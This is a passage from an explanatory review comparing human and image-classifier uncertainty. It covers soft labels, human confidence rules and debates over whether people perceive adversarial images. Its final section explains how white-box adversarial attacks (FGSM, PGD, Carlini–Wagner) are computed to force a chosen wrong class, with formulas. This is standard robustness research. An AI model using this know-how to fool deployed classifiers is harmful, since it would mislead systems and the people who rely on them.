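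When the researchers gave one of the networks, VGG, additional training on CIFAR-10 test photographs with one-hot labels, its score on held-out photographs improved from 0.71 to 0.54. Training on the same photographs with the human shares as soft labels improved it to 0.34. Soft labels that recorded only how often people confuse each pair of classes on average, so that every cat had the same label, improved it to 0.42. Most of the improvement over one-hot labels therefore came from information about which classes people generally confuse, and a smaller part from information about which particular cats look like dogs.

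Accuracy was a poor guide to how well a network matched people. The most accurate of the eight networks, Shake-Shake, was not among the three closest to the human shares. In a separate experiment, networks trained from scratch on human soft labels scored about 5 per cent better than networks trained on one-hot labels on *second-best accuracy*, which concerns the runner-up class. The soft-label networks were also much less confident when they were wrong, and only slightly less confident when they were right.

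Part of the gap between people and networks comes from comparing many people with a single network. When Peterson and colleagues averaged the probabilities of all eight original networks, the cross-entropy with the human shares fell to 0.41, lower than for any of the eight alone. The average still fitted those shares less well than a single VGG trained on them. *Does Model Uncertainty Track Human Ambiguity?* (2026) extends this comparison of groups by sorting pictures according to whether the annotators agree with one another and whether a group of models does.

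Mendes, Romano and Garlan (2025), in *Uncertainty Estimation by Human Perception versus Neural Models*, asked whether the pictures that people disagree about also make networks uncertain. They calculated *entropy* for both people and networks, which is zero when one label has all the probability and rises as the probability spreads across labels. They measured the correlation between human and model entropy on three sets of pictures, using six methods of training or adjusting the networks.

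| Pictures | Human answers per picture | Highest correlation without human soft labels | Correlation after training with human soft labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10H | about 50 | 0.24 | 0.34 |
| CIFAR-N | 4 to 6 | 0.005 | 0.09 |
| ImageNet-16H (with added noise) | 4 to 6 | 0.35 | 0.47 |

A correlation of 0.35 means that one measure accounts for about 12 per cent of the variation in the other, and a correlation of 0.24 for about 6 per cent. Mendes and colleagues found weak but statistically significant correlations between human and model uncertainty on CIFAR-10H and ImageNet-16H. They conclude that there is no significant correlation, but their tests support this only for CIFAR-N.

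The weak correlations may come partly from the human data. With five answers per picture, the measured disagreement can take only a few values, and much of it is chance. On CIFAR-10H, most pictures have almost no disagreement for a network to match. The small number of answers can't fully explain the CIFAR-N result, though, because ImageNet-16H had equally few and gave the highest correlation of the three. The noise added to its pictures probably helped by making some of them hard for both people and networks.

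### How sure one person feels

Pooled single answers don't directly show how unsure each person was, so psychologists who study confidence usually ask people to choose an answer and then rate how sure they are, often from 1 to 4. The researchers then try to work out which calculation would produce those ratings. A classifier's confidence is usually calculated as its largest softmax probability. Similarly, a leading theory of human confidence holds that people report the probability that their chosen answer is correct.

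The Bayesian confidence hypothesis is hard to test with only two options, because the probability of one fixes the probability of the other. Li and Ma (2020) therefore used three in *Confidence reports in decision-making with multiple alternatives violate the Bayesian confidence hypothesis*. Participants saw three clusters of coloured dots, representing groups of people in different shirts, and one black dot. They decided which group the black dot belonged to and rated their confidence.

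Suppose the probabilities of the three groups are 0.50, 0.49 and 0.01 for one dot and 0.50, 0.25 and 0.25 for another. The leading theory predicts equal confidence, because the best option has a probability of 0.50 for both dots. If people compare the best option with the second best, they should be much less sure about the first dot, where the difference is 0.01, than about the second, where it is 0.25. Li and Ma found that the difference between the top two probabilities explained people's confidence ratings better than either the top probability or the entropy of all three.

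Shekhar, Fung and colleagues (2025), in *Using artificial neural networks to reveal the human confidence computation*, used a task closer to image classification. They analysed the answers of 60 people who saw noisy handwritten digits from 1 to 8 for 300 milliseconds each, named them and rated their confidence from 1 to 4. They modelled human vision with RTNet, a neural network whose weights vary randomly. It processes the same picture repeatedly and adds up the scores for each digit until one total reaches a threshold. These totals are the raw evidence and play the role of logits.

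The researchers then tested seven rules for turning the evidence into confidence. Three start from the raw evidence, and four start from *posterior probabilities*, which they calculated with Bayes' theorem from the evidence that the network produced on 9,520 other digits. For each person and each rule, they fitted three cut-off points that divided the result into ratings from 1 to 4. They compared the rules using the Akaike information criterion (AIC), on which a lower score means a better fit.

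| Rule for confidence | Starts from | Average AIC points behind the best rule |
|---|---|---|
| Best option minus second best | raw evidence | 0 |
| Chosen option minus the average of the other seven | posterior probabilities | 11.6 |
| Chosen option minus second best | posterior probabilities | 15.7 |
| Entropy of all eight options | posterior probabilities | 22.4 |
| Chosen option alone | raw evidence | 58.7 |
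| Largest softmax probability | raw evidence | 69.8 |
| Chosen option alone | posterior probabilities | 80.6 |

The best rule is the margin, the gap between the top two logits, which ignores every option below the runner-up. Suppose the top digit has a logit of 10 and the runner-up has 5. If the other six digits have −2 each, the top softmax probability is 0.993. If they have 5 each, it is 0.955. The margin is 5 in both cases, so under this rule a person would be equally confident. Shekhar and colleagues suggest that the rule is a compromise, since it carries more information than the evidence for one option and needs less calculation than a full set of probabilities.

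Softmax did especially badly when people chose the wrong digit: for all eight digits, it predicted more confidence than they reported. Shekhar and colleagues still think softmax may be better for judging how well a network is doing, because it uses all the evidence.

The result for the second-place rule needs more caution. This rule takes p, the probability of the option a person chose, and subtracts the average probability of the other seven options, which is (1 − p)/7. This gives (8p − 1)/7, which rises and falls exactly as p does. Once the researchers have fitted the cut-off points, the rule should therefore predict the same ratings as p alone, as Li and Ma had already noted. Yet it finished 11.6 points behind the best rule, while p alone finished 80.6 points behind. Shekhar and colleagues do not explain the difference. A problem in the fitting may have caused it, and could have affected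 other rules too, including softmax.

In a three-choice study by Comay and colleagues (2023), as summarized by Shekhar and colleagues, subtracting the average probability of the unchosen options from the chosen option's probability also outperformed using either the chosen option's probability alone or the difference between the top two probabilities. This rule is equivalent to using the chosen option's probability only while the number of options stays the same. If two options have probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4, the rule gives 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2. Adding a third option with a probability of zero lowers the average of the unchosen options to 0.2, so the rule gives 0.4. Comay and colleagues' main finding was that irrelevant alternatives increased people's confidence, as this rule would predict.

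The three studies favour three different rules, but they did not all test the same ones. Li and Ma did not test the margin in a network's raw scores. They did test simpler rules that used the positions of the dots and groups instead of probabilities, and these fitted no better than the difference between the top two probabilities. Shekhar and colleagues point out that Li and Ma's task had no objectively correct answers, but this applies only to the first two experiments. In the third, participants learned the correct group after each answer, and the same rule still fitted best, though by less.

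Shekhar and colleagues' result also depends on how well RTNet models a person. They matched the network to the group's average accuracy, not to each participant's, and it answers more consistently than people do when shown the same picture twice. Both they and Li and Ma found that the strength of the runner-up affects how sure people feel. Neither study gives much support to the idea that people report something like the largest softmax probability.

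### When people can answer label by label

All the tasks so far required people to choose exactly one option from a list. For *An Assessment of Human vs. Model Uncertainty in Soft-Label Learning and Calibration*, Pavlovic, Paun and Poesio (2026) recruited 480 people to label about 5,500 images of digits. For each image, the annotator instead answered "yes", "no" or "unsure" separately for every digit from 0 to 9, and could reject all ten. The researchers avoided asking for percentages because people are poor at estimating their own certainty in numbers.

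About half of the images were MNIST digits, chosen to include difficult ones. The rest came from a synthetic collection of ambiguous digits, whose makers had used a neural network to blend pairs of digits, such as a 4 and a 9, and took the labels from an existing digit classifier's softmax probabilities. Pavlovic and colleagues could therefore compare a classifier's probabilities with people's judgements of the same images.

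The annotators agreed unanimously on 60 per cent of the MNIST images and 19 per cent of the ambiguous synthetic ones. Their majority answer differed from the original label for about 3 per cent of the MNIST images, and from the classifier's most likely label for about 33 per cent of the synthetic ones.

Each image had only about six annotators, so some of these changes must be due to chance. If an image is halfway between a 4 and a 9, another six people might produce a different majority. But chance cannot explain all of the changes, because the labels also differed on images where every annotator agreed. On those images, a small network called LeNet matched the human answer 78 per cent of the time when trained on the classifier's labels and 93 per cent when trained on human majority labels.

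Pavlovic and colleagues also trained networks on the full spread of human answers. The table shows LeNet's results on the synthetic digits the annotators disagreed on. The last column is the *Kullback–Leibler divergence*, which would be zero if the network's probabilities exactly matched the shares of annotators who chose each digit.

| Labels used in training | Agreement with the classifier's labels | Agreement with the human majority | Divergence from the human shares |
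|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier's labels | 88.0% | 56.3% | 1.61 |
| Human majority labels | 56.8% | 60.7% | 0.91 |
| Human soft labels | 59.4% | 65.1% | 0.48 |

The network learned the classifier's labels easily, but those labels were a poor guide to what people saw. Replacing them with human majority labels raised agreement with people by 4.4 percentage points, and adding the spread of human answers raised it by another 4.4 points. Earlier work, including Peterson and colleagues' study, had not separated these two effects. Collecting many answers per picture also corrects some wrong labels, and that correction alone can improve a network.

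The original labels were already reliable for the MNIST images that divided annotators, and correcting those labels made almost no difference to LeNet. Soft labels improved its accuracy by 2.9 points and reduced the divergence from 1.66 to 0.67. The spread of answers therefore affected the residual probabilities more than it affected the top label.

Training on human soft labels also lowered networks' confidence on images that people were unsure about. For one of the other networks, the correlation between confidence and the share of unsure annotators on the synthetic digits was −0.10 after training on the classifier's labels, −0.38 after training on majority labels and −0.72 after training on soft labels. These figures come from the final stage of training, so they are not directly comparable with Mendes and colleagues' results. Pavlovic and colleagues warn that their findings come from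 small networks and simple digits, and that a better method of generating labels might produce labels closer to human judgement.

### Ruling out, abstaining and rejecting the list

A person who answers "no" to a label rules it out completely. If an annotator says "yes" to 4, "unsure" to 9 and "no" to the other eight digits, Pavlovic and colleagues' main scoring method gives "yes" a weight of 1 and "unsure" a weight of 0.5. Scaled to sum to 1, the scores are 0.67 for 4, 0.33 for 9 and exactly zero for the rest, which softmax never outputs. The yes-or-no format is closer to separate sigmoids, because the annotator judges each digit separately.

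In *Eliciting and Learning with Soft Labels from Every Annotator*, Collins, Bhatt and Weller (2022) asked 248 people about CIFAR-10 photographs, mostly ones that had divided the CIFAR-10H annotators. Each person gave probabilities for up to two likely labels and marked any labels that were definitely wrong. Unlike a pool of single answers, these responses record which alternatives each person considers possible.

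People can also say that they are unsure. On average, 42 per cent of annotators marked at least one digit "unsure" on a synthetic image, compared with 14 per cent on an MNIST image. Converting these answers into probabilities loses information. Someone who answers "yes" to both 4 and 9 gets the same soft label as someone who answers "unsure" to both, 0.5 for each digit, even though the first person thinks both labels fit and the second can't tell whether either does. A softmax output of 0.5 for each of two digits is ambiguous in the same way.

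Finally, people can reject the whole list. When an annotator answered "no" to all ten digits, Pavlovic and colleagues recorded the image as a non-digit, an eleventh category absent from the original labels. This rarely decided an image's label, because nearly all the images looked like digits. The CIFAR-10H annotators had no such option and had to click one of the ten labels even when they recognised nothing. A person shown a tractor and asked to choose between cat, dog, fox and guacamole would normally say that none fits. If the form accepted only those four answers, people would have to pick one, and the shares choosing each answer would add up to 100 per cent, as a softmax output does.

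## Do people perceive what pushes a classifier towards a wrong class?

Suppose someone alters the cat photograph until the classifier labels it "dog". The picture might contain something faintly dog-like that people overlook because the cat is so obvious, or it might contain nothing that anyone would connect with dogs. Researchers have usually assumed the second. *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (2026), for example, says that the perturbations that fool networks don't fool people. But asking people what the picture shows can't settle the question, because the alteration may slightly influence someone who still answers "cat". Several groups have therefore limited the answers people can give, and they disagree about what the results mean.

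### Guessing the machine's answer

In *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, Zhou and Firestone (2019) first tested people on *fooling images*, which look meaningless but which a network confidently labels as familiar objects. Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune had produced them by an evolutionary search and described such images as "totally unrecognizable to human eyes". Zhou and Firestone told people that a machine had labelled the images, sometimes in surprising ways, and asked them to guess its labels.

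In the first of eight experiments, 200 people saw 48 fooling images, each with two labels. One label came from AlexNet, an early image classifier, and the other was picked at random from the labels of the remaining 47 images. People chose AlexNet's label 74 per cent of the time, whereas guessing would give 50 per cent. They tended to prefer it for 45 of the 48 images.

A random label can be easy to reject. One image is a round golden blob that AlexNet labels "bagel", and people could prefer "bagel" to "pinwheel" just because of the colour. The second experiment therefore used the network's second-ranked label as the alternative, which for the blob was "pretzel". People still tended to agree with the network: 91 per cent of them chose the top label over the second-ranked one more often than not, and agreement was above chance for 71 per cent of the images.

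This experiment bears on residual probabilities because it uses the network's ranking of the classes. If the order below the top label were arbitrary, people should reject the runner-up as easily as a random label. They found it harder. The share of images with above-chance agreement fell from 94 per cent when the alternative was a random label to 71 per cent when it was the runner-up. Zhou and Firestone infer that the runner-up also made some sense to people. The evidence is indirect, because nobody had to choose between the runner-up and a random label, and it covers only the top two of AlexNet's 1,000 classes.

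The researchers then put all 48 labels on the screen at once. Most people still matched the network more often than chance, whether they were guessing the machine's answer or answering "What is this?" The other four experiments used images resembling television static, handwritten digits with altered pixels, photographs with a patch of noise in one corner, and computer-rendered objects with altered textures. Because the correct digit was obvious, the researchers left it out of the options and asked which other digit the machine had classified each image as.

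None of these experiments tested changes too faint to notice. In a well-known example, tiny changes across a photograph of a panda make a network label it "gibbon", and Zhou and Firestone doubt that anyone could see the gibbon. They attribute this to the limits of eyesight, not to how people categorise objects. Some of these changes are too small to alter any pixel on a monitor.

### How much agreement there was

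Zhou and Firestone mostly reported the share of people who matched the network more often than chance. This share was often close to 90 per cent, but that doesn't mean people matched the network 90 per cent of the time. Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers (2020), in *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*, reanalysed the data to find the average agreement.

| Images and task | Options | People above chance | Average agreement | Expected from guessing |
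|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fooling images, random alternative | 2 | 98% | 74.2% | 50% |
| Fooling images, runner-up as alternative | 2 | 91% | 61.6% | 50% |
| Fooling images, guess the machine's label | 48 | 88% | 10.1% | 2.1% |
| Fooling images, "What is this?" | 48 | 90% | 10.0% | 2.1% |
| Television static | 8 | 81% | 29.0% | 12.5% |
| Altered digits | 9 | 89% | 16.0% | 11.1% |
| Photographs with a noise patch | 2 | 87% | 73.5% | 50% |
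| Rendered objects | 2 | 83% | 59.6% | 50% |

Someone guessing among 48 labels on all 48 images would expect to match the network once, so Zhou and Firestone counted people with two or more matches as agreeing with it above chance. They also counted half of the people with exactly one match. Dujmović and colleagues calculate that, by this method, 45 per cent of blindfolded participants would appear to agree with the network. None of the 335 people in the two 48-label experiments matched the network on half or more of the images.

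People probably used a colour or a shape to rule out unlikely labels when they did not recognise the object. If they had either recognised it or guessed at random, they would have needed to recognise it in 48 per cent of the images to average 74 per cent with two labels, but in only 8 per cent to average 10 per cent with 48 labels. The images were the same, so recognition alone is unlikely to explain both results. Ruling out labels helps most when there is only one alternative, which would explain the higher average with two labels. However, some of the drop may come from the task, since people often answered too quickly to have read all 48 labels.

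The answers to individual images fit this explanation. In the 48-label experiments, the network's label was on average only the ninth or tenth most popular choice. When people answered "What is this?", Dujmović and colleagues found only one image for which a majority chose the network's label, "chainlink fence", and that image looks like a chainlink fence.

### Changing the options and the images

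If people were ruling out labels by colour or shape, they should agree with the network less often when every option shares that feature. Dujmović and colleagues tested this with ten of the fooling images. One contains a fluorescent orange curve, and a network labels it "volcano" with more than 99 per cent confidence. They asked 100 people to choose between volcano, lighter, missile and table lamp, all of which fit an orange curve. Across the ten images, people chose the network's label 28.5 per cent of the time, barely above the 25 per cent expected from guessing. Another 100 people, who saw the network's label with three random alternatives, chose the network's label 49.8 per cent of the time.

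This result weakens the evidence from the runner-up experiment. The network gave lighter, missile and table lamp a combined probability of less than 1 per cent, yet people found such labels nearly as fitting as its top choice. Dujmović and colleagues argue that when the top label has almost all the probability, the runner-up isn't necessarily the alternative people find most tempting. People may therefore accept the network's second choice of "pretzel" for a golden blob as reasonable and still rank most other labels differently from the network.

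Firestone reviewed Dujmović and colleagues' critique for *eLife*, which published the reviews and replies alongside the paper. Firestone objected that the researchers had picked the competing labels by eye, so it was no surprise that other people found them tempting too. Zhou and Firestone had never claimed that the network's label would be people's first choice among all 1,000.

In a second experiment, 100 people picked the most and least typical of five fooling images for each of ten categories. Two new groups then chose between four labels for each image. Agreement was well above chance for the most typical images and below chance for the least typical. The network was equally confident about both sets, so its confidence was a poor guide to what people could see in an image.

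The third experiment compared images that fooled ImageNet classifiers with images that fooled handwritten-digit classifiers. With ten options, average agreement was 26 per cent for the ImageNet classifiers and close to the chance level of 10 per cent for the digit classifiers.

In the fourth experiment, Dujmović and colleagues generated their own static images by adjusting random pixels until a network gave a chosen class a probability above 99 per cent. People saw three of these images beside five real photographs from one class and picked which of the three contained that object. They did no better than chance, either overall or on any single image. Firestone accepted this result but would explain it by the limits of eyesight. Dujmović and colleagues reply that eyesight can't be the main explanation for adversarial images in general, because some attacks change an object's colour or pose,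 which people can see.

Different networks can also disagree about a fooling image, so a mismatch between one network and people may not mean much. For the last experiment, the researchers chose 20 images that at least nine out of ten networks labelled the same way. This time they based the competing labels on names that 20 other people had suggested for the images. Two networks agreed more than 90 per cent of the time, but a network and a person agreed only about 10 per cent of the time, below the 25 per cent expected from guessing.

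Both sides accept that average agreement in the original experiments was above chance. Firestone argues by analogy that if 95 per cent of dieters lose even a little weight, it is wrong to call the diet totally ineffective. Dujmović and colleagues answer that Nguyen and colleagues had claimed only that unrecognisable images can be made, and had noted that some of theirs were recognisable once the viewer knew the label. They also point out that Zhou and Firestone went beyond refuting "totally unrecognizable" and concluded that people can appreciate "deeper features" that separate the network's top label from close competitors. The new experiments do not contradict the finding of above-chance agreement, but they give good reason to doubt that people can appreciate such features.

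### A weak signal under a strong one

Most of these images had visible patterns or conspicuous noise. Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues (2023), in *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception*, instead studied faint changes to ordinary photographs. They distinguish the *predominant signal*, the original content, from the *subordinate signal*, the added perturbation. In a cat photograph perturbed towards "dog", the cat is the predominant signal, but the subordinate signal determines the network's label. People answer from the predominant signal, so they will say "cat" whether or not the perturbation has affected them.

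To detect a small effect, the researchers showed people two versions of the same photograph side by side, with no time limit. For example, they might perturb one copy of an omelette photograph towards "cat" and another towards "truck", then ask which looks more like a cat. The omelette is equally obvious in both, so people can't use it to choose. The researchers ran three such experiments with about 390 people each. The table gives 95 per cent confidence intervals for how far choices shifted from an even split towards the network's answer.

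| First version | Second version | Lean, in percentage points | Possible confound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perturbed towards its true class | Perturbed away from its true class | 3 to 5 | One version may simply look sharper |
| Perturbed towards a wrong class | Same perturbation, flipped left to right | 5 to 7 | One version may look more distorted |
| Perturbed towards a wrong class | Perturbed towards another wrong class | 5 to 7 | People may interpret the odd question differently |

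Flipping the perturbation keeps its size and overall statistics but breaks its alignment with the picture. In a separate check, people found the unflipped versions more distorted, but this didn't explain their choices. The third comparison also rules out a general preference for one of the two pictures, because people's answers about the same pair changed with the question. The three comparisons are more convincing together than any one alone because each addresses a weakness in another.

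The perturbations changed each colour value by at most 2, 4, 8 or 16 steps out of 255, and people's tendency to choose the network's answer grew with the size of the change. At 2 steps it was detectable but very small. In the third comparison, people chose the network's answer on 52 per cent of trials at that size, while a network that had not been used to make the perturbations chose it on 85.3 per cent. Inattention pulls people's results towards 50 per cent, but Veerabadran and colleagues consider this a minor factor. When people classified single pictures, they made few mistakes even at 16 steps.

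In an earlier experiment in the same paper, 38 people briefly saw perturbed pictures and chose between the true class and the class the perturbation favoured. They made errors 4 to 9 percentage points more often than when the same perturbation was turned upside down. This is weaker evidence, because the changes were larger, up to 32 steps, and may have hidden important parts of the picture.

People preferred perturbations from networks with *self-attention* to those from *convolutional* networks. Self-attention can relate distant parts of a picture directly, while convolutional networks build up from small neighbouring areas. The self-attention perturbations followed the edges in the photographs more closely, but the correlation between edge strength and people's choices was only 0.16, so edges explain at most a small part of the effect.

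### Perturbations that people do notice

How much a perturbation changes what people see depends heavily on the network used to make it. In *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts* (Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo, 2023), people saw perturbed photographs for a fifth of a second and chose between nine animal categories. Perturbations from a standard network had almost no effect on their answers. When the perturbations came from a network trained to resist small perturbations, people chose a category other than the original about 90 per cent of the time at the largest of the main perturbation budgets. When these perturbations were aimed at a particular wrong category, people chose it about 60 per cent of the time, compared with 11 per cent expected from guessing.

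That budget amounts to a typical change of about 20 brightness steps per colour value. It is less than a quarter of the typical distance between two unrelated photographs, but ten times the budget used to train the network. Perturbations also had to be about twice as strong to cause the same disruption in people as in a second network of the same kind.

People can plainly see the evidence for the new class in these pictures, so it is debatable whether the classifier's new label is wrong. If most viewers report seeing a bird in an altered photograph of a dog, "bird" may be a fair description of it.

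### Images on the boundary between classes

Researchers can also generate a new image that falls between two classes, instead of altering a clear one. Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2025) did this with handwritten digits in *Synthesizing Images on Perceptual Boundaries of ANNs*. They steered an image generator either towards images to which a single classifier would assign equal probabilities for two digits, such as 3 and 7, or towards images that one classifier would label 3 and a second would label 7. The generator kept the results looking like handwriting.

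After exclusions, 246 people gave 116,715 answers about 19,943 images, choosing from all ten digits. People disagreed about more than half of the images. For nearly 80 per cent of the images, at least four fifths of the answers were one or both of the intended digits. Wei and colleagues counted an image as a success if it met that threshold and each intended digit got at least 10 per cent of the answers. With about six answers per image, one answer was enough to reach 10 per cent, so one person's mistake could make an image count as a success.

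The classifiers were good at producing ambiguous digits but poor at predicting which ones people would find most ambiguous. For one network, the correlation between its uncertainty and people's was 0.08, which rose to 0.74 after the network was trained on people's answers.

Wei and colleagues then trained separate models on the answers of 18 people and used them to make images that two particular people were meant to see as different digits. The share of images that split a pair between the two intended digits was about 3 percentage points higher than with the earlier images. Among those splits, the share in which both people chose the digit intended for them rose by about 12 points. People's boundaries between digits therefore differ in ways that a model can partly learn. But the images were new and ambiguous, so the results don't show that people notice a faint perturbation in a clear photograph.

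Newer work finds that people and classifiers can label images very differently even when the classifiers resist attacks. In *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026) took four such classifiers and generated 1,008 images, each of which made two of them confidently disagree, for example between "lion" and "race car". Sixty people chose between the two labels, with ten judging each image. The majority choice of the other participants predicted a person's answer about 86 per cent of the time, while each classifier predicted it between 48.6 and 51.3 per cent of the time.

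The four classifiers' scores had to average about 50 per cent, because the two used for each image always favoured opposite labels and each human answer matched exactly one of them. All four scored close to that average, so none was closer to people than the rest. A fairer comparison comes from 17 other attack-resistant classifiers that Reznik and colleagues had not used to make the images. These matched people's answers 67.3 per cent of the time on average, while people matched one another 81.3 per cent of the time. Gaziv and colleagues' results are compatible with this, because a network can be used to find some changes that sway people even if many of its class boundaries differ from theirs.

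### What a forced choice can measure

A forced choice can reveal influences too weak to change what people say they see. Veerabadran and colleagues needed one to detect a bias of two percentage points in the choices of people who would have named the photograph correctly if asked. But a forced choice doesn't reveal what those people experienced. Someone who picks the more "cat-like" omelette may see a hint of fur, notice a slightly different texture, or have no idea why they chose it.

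Zhou and Firestone distinguish between looking like something and looking to *be* that thing. A cloud can look like a dog without anyone taking it for one. Their fooling images look more like bagels and pinwheels than like baseballs, but they don't look to be bagels or pinwheels. A classifier with a fixed list of classes has no separate output for resemblance, and the people in these experiments had no separate answer for it either.

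Better answer options can recover some of the information lost in a forced choice. Reznik and colleagues had people mark each choice as certain, hesitating or guessing. When they took these ratings and the strength of the models' predictions into account, they found a weak positive match between people and two of the four classifiers.

*A New Kind of Adversarial Example* (Borji, 2026) studies the reverse of the usual attack, changing a picture drastically while the classifier keeps its original, correct label with almost full confidence. Borji lets people answer "cannot tell" to separate recognition from lucky guesses. A pilot supported the idea that people stop recognizing the object before the classifier does, but it had only five participants.

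The list of options itself helps people. Zhou and Firestone doubt that people could easily have identified the labels of most of their images without some idea of the options. In everyday life, people usually have no such list, though there are exceptions. For example, a driver who notices odd marks on a speed-limit sign knows which other numbers it could show.

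## How does an attacker who knows the model make an unlikely class win?

In a white-box attack, the attacker calculates how to change the picture. The attacker computes a *gradient*, which lists how fast a chosen quantity would rise or fall as each colour value in the picture changes, and then adjusts the values accordingly. Suppose the attacker wants the classifier to label the cat photograph "guacamole", which has a probability of 0.000006. The attacker must first decide which quantity to raise or lower.

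### Why attacks use logarithms or logits

Guacamole's probability is the obvious choice, but it hardly responds at first. If pₜ is the target class's probability and zₜ its logit, the probability changes with the logit at the rate

∂pₜ/∂zₜ = pₜ(1 − pₜ)

For guacamole this is about 0.000006. Raising its logit by a whole unit would raise its probability only to 0.000017. The logarithm of the probability responds much faster:

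∂ log pₜ/∂zₜ = 1 − pₜ

The derivative of a logarithm is the derivative of the quantity divided by the quantity itself, so the tiny factor pₜ cancels, leaving 0.999994 for guacamole. The log-probability also falls as any other class's logit rises, at a rate equal to that class's probability, which is 0.9924 for cat, 0.0067 for dog and 0.0009 for fox. At the start, the attack therefore works almost entirely by closing the gap between the guacamole and cat logits. If dog's probability rose during the attack, the attack would push dog's logit down harder.

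The two gradients point in the same direction and differ only in length. With unlimited numerical precision, an attack that used only the direction would work equally well with either. Their lengths matter when a computer rounds tiny gradients to zero, or when the attack has to balance progress towards the target against keeping the change small.

In *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, Carlini and Wagner (2016) compared seven quantities that an attacker could minimise while keeping the change to the input small. The table shows their results for four of these on MNIST digits, using the search method that worked best for plain probabilities.

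| Quantity the attack minimises | Success, random target | Success, hardest target |
|---|---|---|
| Shortfall of the target's probability from 0.5 | 71% | 35% |
| Highest other probability minus the target's | 74% | 53% |
| Minus the log of the target's probability (cross-entropy) | 100% | 100% |
| Highest other logit minus the target's | 100% | 100% |

The first quantity needed an average weight of about a million to start the search. Carlini and Wagner explain that the gradient is about one in a million near the original image but about one half near the closest adversarial example, so a weight large enough at the start is far too large later. Cross-entropy always succeeded, but for random targets it needed changes about a fifth larger than the logit gap did.

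Logarithms help less in an untargeted attack, which usually raises the loss on the correct class. That loss is minus the log of cat's probability, and it changes with cat's logit at a rate of only 1 − 0.9924 = 0.0076, the total residual probability. In a more confident network, rounding can make the top probability exactly 1 and this rate zero. The logit margin avoids the problem because it changes by one unit when either of its two logits changes by one unit.

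Log-probabilities are also useful in searches that don't follow gradients. To make images that two classifiers label differently, Reznik and colleagues maximised the sum of two log-probabilities, such as one classifier's for "lion" and the other's for "race car". The sum approaches its maximum of zero only if both probabilities approach 1.

### Three standard attacks

In the formulas below, L(x, y) is the cross-entropy loss for picture x with label y, and ∇ₓL is its gradient with respect to the picture's colour values. The *fast gradient sign method* (FGSM), which Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) introduced in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, takes a single step:

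untargeted: x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓL(x, y))

targeted: x′ = x − ε · sign(∇ₓL(x, t))

Here y is the correct label, t is the target and ε is the perturbation budget. The sign function keeps only the direction of each gradient entry, so nearly every colour value moves by the full budget. With a budget of 8 brightness steps, a red value of 120 becomes either 112 or 128. The untargeted version raises the loss on "cat", and the targeted version lowers the loss on "guacamole".

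This single step made a simple softmax classifier mislabel 99.9 per cent of MNIST test digits, with an average confidence of 79.3 per cent, although people could still read the digits. In the panda example, the network went from 57.7 per cent confidence in "panda" to 99.3 per cent in "gibbon".

*Projected gradient descent* (PGD) takes many smaller steps and recomputes the gradient after each one. Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, credit it to Madry and colleagues and write the untargeted version as

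xₖ₊₁ = Π(xₖ + α · sign(∇ₓL(xₖ, y)))

The step size α is smaller than the budget. If a colour value moves too far, the projection Π returns it to the nearest allowed value. With a budget of 8 and steps of 2, a value that keeps moving in one direction reaches the limit after four steps and stays there. It can turn back if the gradient changes sign. A targeted attack subtracts the step instead of adding it and uses the target t in place of y. Stevinson and colleagues ran 50 steps, each a quarter of the budget, and restarted the attack five times.

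FGSM and PGD look for a wrong label within a fixed budget. Carlini and Wagner's attack looks for the smallest change that produces the target label, by minimising

‖x′ − x‖² + c · f(x′), where f(x′) = max(max{zᵢ : i ≠ t} − zₜ, −κ)

The first term is the sum of the squared changes to the colour values. The second is a *margin loss*, based on the highest other logit minus the target's. For guacamole it starts at 10 − (−2) = 12 and reaches zero when guacamole's logit equals the highest other logit. If κ (kappa) is zero, the loss stops falling there. If κ is 5, it keeps falling until guacamole leads by 5 logit units, which gives guacamole a probability of at most 0.993. The attacker tries different values of the weight c and keeps the smallest one that succeeds.

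For an untargeted attack, the margin loss is the correct class's logit minus the highest other logit, which starts at 5 for the cat photograph. Carlini and Wagner ran only targeted attacks. They describe an untargeted attack as a faster but often less accurate substitute for running a targeted attack on each wrong class and keeping the result closest to the original image.

### How far away is an unlikely class?

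How much the picture has to change to close guacamole's gap of 12 logit units depends on how sensitive the gap is to the colour values. A colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values, three per pixel. If all of them move by ε in whichever direction narrows the gap, a linear approximation gives

reduction in the gap ≈ ε × n × m

where n is the number of values and m is the gap's average absolute sensitivity to one value, on a scale from 0 for black to 1 for full brightness. With a budget of 8/255, ε × n is about 4,722, so the attack closes a gap of 12 if m is about 0.0025. At that sensitivity, taking one colour value all the way from black to full brightness would typically change the gap by only 0.0025.

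Goodfellow and colleagues made this argument for linear models in general. Adding inputs increases the total effect without increasing the largest change to any single input. A CIFAR-10 image has only 3,072 values, so closing the same gap with the same budget would require an average sensitivity of about 0.12, or 49 times as much.

The attacker has to coordinate the changes. If all the values in the larger picture were equally sensitive and each moved up or down at random, most of the effects would cancel, and the gap would typically change by about 0.03 instead of 12.

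An unlikely class can even be closer than the runner-up. Suppose that the average sensitivity is 0.001 for the gap between cat and dog and 0.004 for the gap between cat and guacamole. Dog would then draw level with cat after a change of about 8.5 brightness steps per value, and guacamole after about 5.1, even though dog starts out 1,100 times as probable. (Guacamole would also have to stay ahead of dog.)

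Carlini and Wagner measured such distances on Inception v3, an ImageNet classifier with no defence against attacks. The table gives the largest change to any colour value, averaged over successful attacks, in brightness steps out of 255. The *iterative* method is a forerunner of PGD.

| Attack | Any wrong label | Random target | Least likely class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carlini and Wagner's | 1.0 (100% succeeded) | 1.5 (100%) | 2.6 (100%) |
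| Iterative gradient sign | 1.0 (100%) | 2.6 (99%) | 7.7 (98%) |
| FGSM | 1.0 (100%) | 16.3 (2%) | none (0%) |

With the best attack, reaching even the least likely class took a change of less than 3 brightness steps. Unlikely classes were still farther away than likely ones, about 2.5 times as far in brightness steps and about 7 times as far in Euclidean distance.

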